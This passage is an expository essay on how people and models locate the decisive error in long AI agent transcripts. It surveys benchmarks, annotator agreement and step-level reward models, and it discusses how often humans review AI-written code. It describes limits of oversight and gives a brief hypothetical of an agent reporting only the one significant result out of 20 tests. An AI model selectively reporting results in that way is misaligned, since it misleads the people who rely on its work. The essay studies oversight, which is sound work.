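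- Step 5: It divides the cost by 225 to get the cost per visitor.
- Step 6: It writes a ten-page report that recommends closing on Sundays.

The file has a zero for each of the 13 Sundays when the counter was out of order. Without those zeros the Sunday average is 300, almost the same as on other days.

A reader can't find this error from the ten-page report or the agent's messages, because the zeros and the remark about the counter are in the tool results. Checking the recommendation doesn't help either, because there is no correct answer to compare it with, and the library might reasonably close on Sundays even with 300 visitors.

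The boundaries between steps aren't obvious, either. A person could count each tool call and its result as two steps, or count steps 4 and 5 as one. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, in which a travel-planning agent mistook nightly hotel prices for the price of a two-night stay. The agent made the mistake in a single output containing five tool calls, which the log records as steps 73 to 77. The reference label is step 73. Two people who chose steps 73 and 76 would have found the same mistake, but a strict score would count them as disagreeing.

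### Which step was wrong

Researchers who label transcripts have used definitions that pick out different steps in the library example.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the library example, that is step 2, where the wrong average first appears. *LongRCA Bench* would also label step 2, because it marks the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. The same paper describes TraceElephant, a dataset whose labels mark the point at which failure became inevitable. That is arguably step 6, since the agent could have gone back to the visitor counts at any time before then.

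In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label several moments in each failed run, including the first visible sign of an error. Here that sign is the memo in step 4. If a checker marks a step wrong only when it was unreasonable given what the agent knew, the first wrong step is step 5, where the agent used the average again after reading the memo. Averaging the whole file in step 2 was reasonable, though a careful analyst might have looked for zeros.

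Judging whether a step was reasonable requires knowing what the agent had seen. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), TraceElephant supplies the context the agent saw at every step. Many other logs contain only what the agent produced.

Some failed runs may have no wrong step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A labeller required to name a wrong step in every failed run would have to blame a correct step in such cases.

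### Correcting each step before the next

In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) extended step labelling from mathematics to tool use. They wrote 485 questions that require several tools in sequence, such as a web search followed by a calculation. A model proposed a plan, then worked through it in steps, each consisting of a thought, a choice of tool and the input for that tool. Annotators marked each part correct if it was a reasonable action towards the answer. When a part was wrong, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

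This avoids the dispute over how to label a valid deduction from a false premise, because every step follows a history that a person has approved. But the finished transcript doesn't show whether the model would have detected its own mistake, or what it would have done next.

The method also depends on the annotator spotting the error when it occurs. In the library example, an annotator at step 2 would know no more than the agent and would probably approve the average. Two steps later, the annotator would learn from the memo that this was a mistake, and would then have to go back to step 2, or correct step 5 and leave step 2 marked as sound.

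Nath and colleagues used the same procedure to create training data for reward models, with GPT-4o in place of the human annotators. They then used the reward models to choose among 30 attempts at each question. On attempts by a Llama model not trained for the task, a process reward model chose a correct answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a reward model trained on whole attempts. On attempts by a version of Llama trained for the task, the process reward model led by about 11 percentage points.

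They also varied the size of the unit. The table gives the share of questions on which the process reward model chose a correct answer from the trained Llama's attempts.

| Unit that the reward model learned to score | With the tool's result | Without the tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Each part of a step separately | 49.5% | 45.7% |

Smaller units gave worse results. Nath and colleagues suspect that the labels on smaller units were noisier. A thought such as "I should look up the population" is hard to judge apart from the search that follows it. Including the tool's result helped with units of either size.

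However, the process reward model's lead depends on the odd choice to score each attempt by its best step. When Nath and colleagues used the worst step, the average or the product of the step scores instead, the model chose a correct answer only 23% to 26% of the time, far less often than the reward model trained on whole attempts. They explain that these rules give low scores to attempts in which the agent made a wrong step but recovered. The best-scoring step also tended to come late, when success or failure was probably easier to see. The process reward model may therefore have been recognising attempts that were about to succeed, so the result is weak evidence that it could find wrong steps.

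### How people labelled the 2025 transcripts

In ToolComp, the annotators intervened as the work progressed, but more often a person receives a finished transcript and has to work out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents in the Who&When dataset. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps, and the other 58 have between 5 and 130.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the experts had to visit the site to check whether the fact was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels, and discussed those until they agreed. On one set of questions, they left out most of the more elaborate system's runs because the logs were too long to annotate. The dataset therefore probably makes the task look easier than it is.

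In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every error they found, not just the one that caused the failure. They marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts. Labelling a transcript took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking added another 80 minutes. The checkers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the steps they reviewed. Deshpande and colleagues call this high agreement, but the checkers could see the existing labels. The annotators also did not verify facts outside the transcript.

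The annotators can't have read everything in the transcript. Transcripts of web-research tasks average about 287,000 tokens, or very roughly 215,000 words. Reading that in 30 minutes would require reading about 7,000 words a minute. Much of the text is probably formatting and repetition, so the annotators could skip a lot of it, but they had to decide what to skip.

These transcripts have only about eight labelled steps each, so a step averages some 35,000 tokens, or around 26,000 words. That is more than six times as long as the 4,000-word trial report in the earlier example. Any claim that labellers have an easier job because they judge steps therefore has to take the length of the steps into account.

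Later teams have mostly used models to reduce the reading. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, and the researchers call reading them end to end without guidance "prohibitively slow". Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested where the errors might be, and one annotator per run then checked, moved or rejected its suggestions. In *Counsel* (2026), people needed 20 to 30 minutes per run just to judge errors that models had already flagged. An annotator who starts from a model's suggestions can easily reject a bad one, but may never look at passages the model didn't flag.

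### Reading the whole log or one step at a time

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used Who&When to compare two ways of checking the same logs. GPT-4o either read a whole log and named the wrong step, or went through the log in order and stopped at the first step it judged mistaken. The table shows the results for the 58 runs by the more elaborate system.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Whole log at once | One step at a time |
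|---|---|---|
| Names the responsible agent | 54% | 34% |
| Names the exact step | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Comes within five steps | 43% | 34% |

Judging one step at a time found the exact step where the failure began slightly more often, but only by about two runs out of 58. Reading the whole log was much better for identifying the responsible agent and roughly where the failure began, perhaps because assigning responsibility requires comparing what several agents did.

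On the 126 shorter runs, judging single steps located the error 20% of the time on average, compared with 13% for reading the whole log and 19% for guessing at random. Providing the correct final answer helped more, raising the accuracy of the step-by-step method on these runs from 15% to 26%, but it made no consistent difference on the 58 longer runs.

Models also did poorly on TRAIL, where the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on web research and 5% on software tasks when it had to identify both the location and the type of error. Models did worse on longer transcripts, but those may also have contained harder errors.

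### The results in 2026

Newer models do better on the same data. *LongRCA Bench* reports that five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash located the error in 30% to 36% of all the Who&When runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao and Li) reports on only the 126 shorter runs. The best method it tested found the error in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing.

But the transcripts have also become longer. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs from software, web-browsing, travel-planning and similar tasks, and the runs average 156 recorded steps. In half of them, the agent continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error.

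At least two people independently labeled each of 294 of these runs. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, steps within five of each other 50.3% of the time, and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. The annotators were computer science graduate students who knew how the task's evaluator had scored the run and had a model's summary to help them navigate.

If the annotators worked independently, these figures imply that the average annotator picked the step in the final label at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63² is about 0.40. Three mathematicians had similar trouble locating the first error in a proof, but this result is worse because only two people had to agree.

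The table shows how often three current models found the exact step in a sample of 200 runs.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| One step at a time | 6.5% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Search, then compare | 27.0% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

Judging one step at a time no longer has any advantage in these longer runs. One likely reason is that an early false alarm hides the real error, as in first-error labelling.

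The researchers developed the method in the bottom row. A model summarises the log in segments and lists suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with earlier instructions from one agent to another, and judges whether the error was already in the instructions. This nearly quadrupled DeepSeek's accuracy compared with reading the whole log at once. Removing parts of the method one at a time lowered accuracy each time, but never by enough to rule out chance, so it isn't clear which part helps most.

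Accuracy on Who&When was much higher than on *LongRCA Bench* with the same model and methods, but the researchers warn against attributing the gap to length, because the tasks also differ. Within *LongRCA Bench*, every method did best on the shortest runs. Accuracy didn't fall steadily after that, and the search method did better on the longest group of runs (23.6%) than on the next longest (18.6%).

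### Errors that stay hidden

*Failure as a Process* helps explain why finished transcripts are hard to diagnose. The researchers labelled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, averaging 42 steps. By step 7, half of the runs contained their decisive error. By about step 12, half had reached a point from which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of trouble. A checker who waits for visible trouble will therefore often start looking after the agent has built several more steps on the error.

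In the hotel-price example, the agents checked the itinerary repeatedly and corrected a separate mistake in the budget, but left the hotel price unchanged. Someone reading those checks could easily conclude that the budget was sound.

The annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed much better than those in *LongRCA Bench*, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels. But both annotators of each run started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of their agreement. Measuring how much would require a group of annotators who worked without the draft. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls finding the decisive error in a long run "inherently ambiguous". It had three annotators label each run and kept a label when at least two of them agreed.

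Planting errors would remove some of the ambiguity. *ReCast* (2026) describes a dataset called Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, far more planted errors than anyone has put into journal manuscripts. But the runs average only 7.5 steps, according to *LongRCA Bench*, and people reviewed just 100 of them. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs have more than one acceptable answer even when the error was planted. Giving the runs to human checkers without telling them where the errors are could measure how many errors people miss in a transcript, but no such result seems to be public.

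### Verdicts on whole runs

People agree much more about whether an agent completed its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. They marked each of a task's listed requirements as met or not. Two annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed the whole task in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88, so the agreement wasn't mainly due to chance.

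The comparison with the 40% agreement in *LongRCA Bench* is only rough, because agreement is easier to reach on a yes-or-no verdict than on one step out of 156. It still gives some reason to doubt that smaller units are easier to judge. A person can open the spreadsheet the agent was supposed to fill in and see whether the right numbers are there, but deciding which of 156 actions ruined it requires reconstructing what the agent was trying to do.

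The list of requirements probably accounts for much of this agreement. *CatchBench* tested automated methods that had to tell failed runs from successful ones using only the finished transcript. Given one failed and one successful run, the best method ranked the failed run as more suspicious 85% of the time on software tasks but only 66.5% of the time on customer-service tasks. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers point out that a low score doesn't show whether the method is weak or the transcript lacks the necessary evidence.

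A library that wants advice on Sunday opening has no list of requirements that would expose the wrong average. If it required the report to give a cost per visitor, the faulty report would still pass.

### Research done by agents

Research papers are even harder to check, because the people who ask for them don't know the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) got expert verdicts by using two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The researchers gave agents the central question of each paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the results.

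The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they could not make substantial progress on the research questions. Most individual steps may well have been sound, since the code ran and the experiments finished. A labeller who checked only whether each step worked as intended could have approved nearly all of them.

The authors had spent a long time on the same question, so they knew what a good answer had to contain. An ordinary reviewer has neither that knowledge nor six days of logs. But two papers are a very small sample, the authors presumably knew they were judging an AI's work, and an author may be hard on a rival approach. The study also doesn't count how many errors the authors found, so it doesn't measure their recall.

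An agent's code and logs can contain evidence that its paper leaves out. Suppose an agent tests a new training method with 20 settings, none of which has any real effect, and reports only the one that reached p < 0.05. As with the switched outcomes in the drug trial, running so many tests makes at least one false positive likely (64% if the tests are independent). The paper accurately describes one experiment, but a checker with the log can search for every experiment the agent started and find all 20 in a minute or two.

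So giving a checker more material can improve detection, even though it makes the work longer. The extra material helps a checker who can search it and has some idea of what to look for, but a checker who has to read everything from the beginning may be worse off. Reading a log of 65,000 tokens at 250 words a minute would take more than three hours. In *LongRCA Bench*, the same model did far better with the same logs when it could pick out passages and compare them, which is consistent with this. That evidence comes from models, and people may search less thoroughly.

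### Code that few people read

Programmers propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main version. AI tools have made such changes much faster to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a "2x mandate", apparently an instruction to double output.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The researchers conclude that human reviewers didn't get any faster, and that the company kept pace by letting work skip human review.

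If nobody reads a change, no person can catch an error in it, however short the change is. Unread changes are common outside the company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, both on changes written with AI and on those written without it. They may have been paying less attention, or there may have been less to object to.

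A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. If the company had merged many more bad changes, one might expect more reverts. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose to about 1.8 times theirs. Reverts as a share of all pull requests fell slightly across the company.

This is decent evidence against a flood of obvious failures. People notice and undo a change that stops the website from loading, whether or not anyone reviewed it. But they revert a change only after noticing a problem, so the revert rate depends on the share of errors they notice as well as the number of errors. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed at first, and people notice and revert half of them, a revert rate of 2.5%. Later, 144 of 1,800 changes are flawed, and people notice and revert only 30% of those, or 43, a revert rate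 of 2.4%. The revert rate is almost the same, but the number of flawed changes still in use has grown from 25 to 101. Nothing in the study shows that this happened.

Reverts also don't capture errors that programmers fix with a later change instead of undoing the original one. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

One comparison in the study accounts for the number of lines in each change. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Length can't explain these differences. The AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure, or reviewers may have trusted them less.

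The company could estimate what reviewers miss by asking engineers to examine a random sample of merged changes in detail, including some that no person had reviewed. Planting harmless errors in a test copy of the code would measure recall directly, as planted errors did for the *BMJ*.
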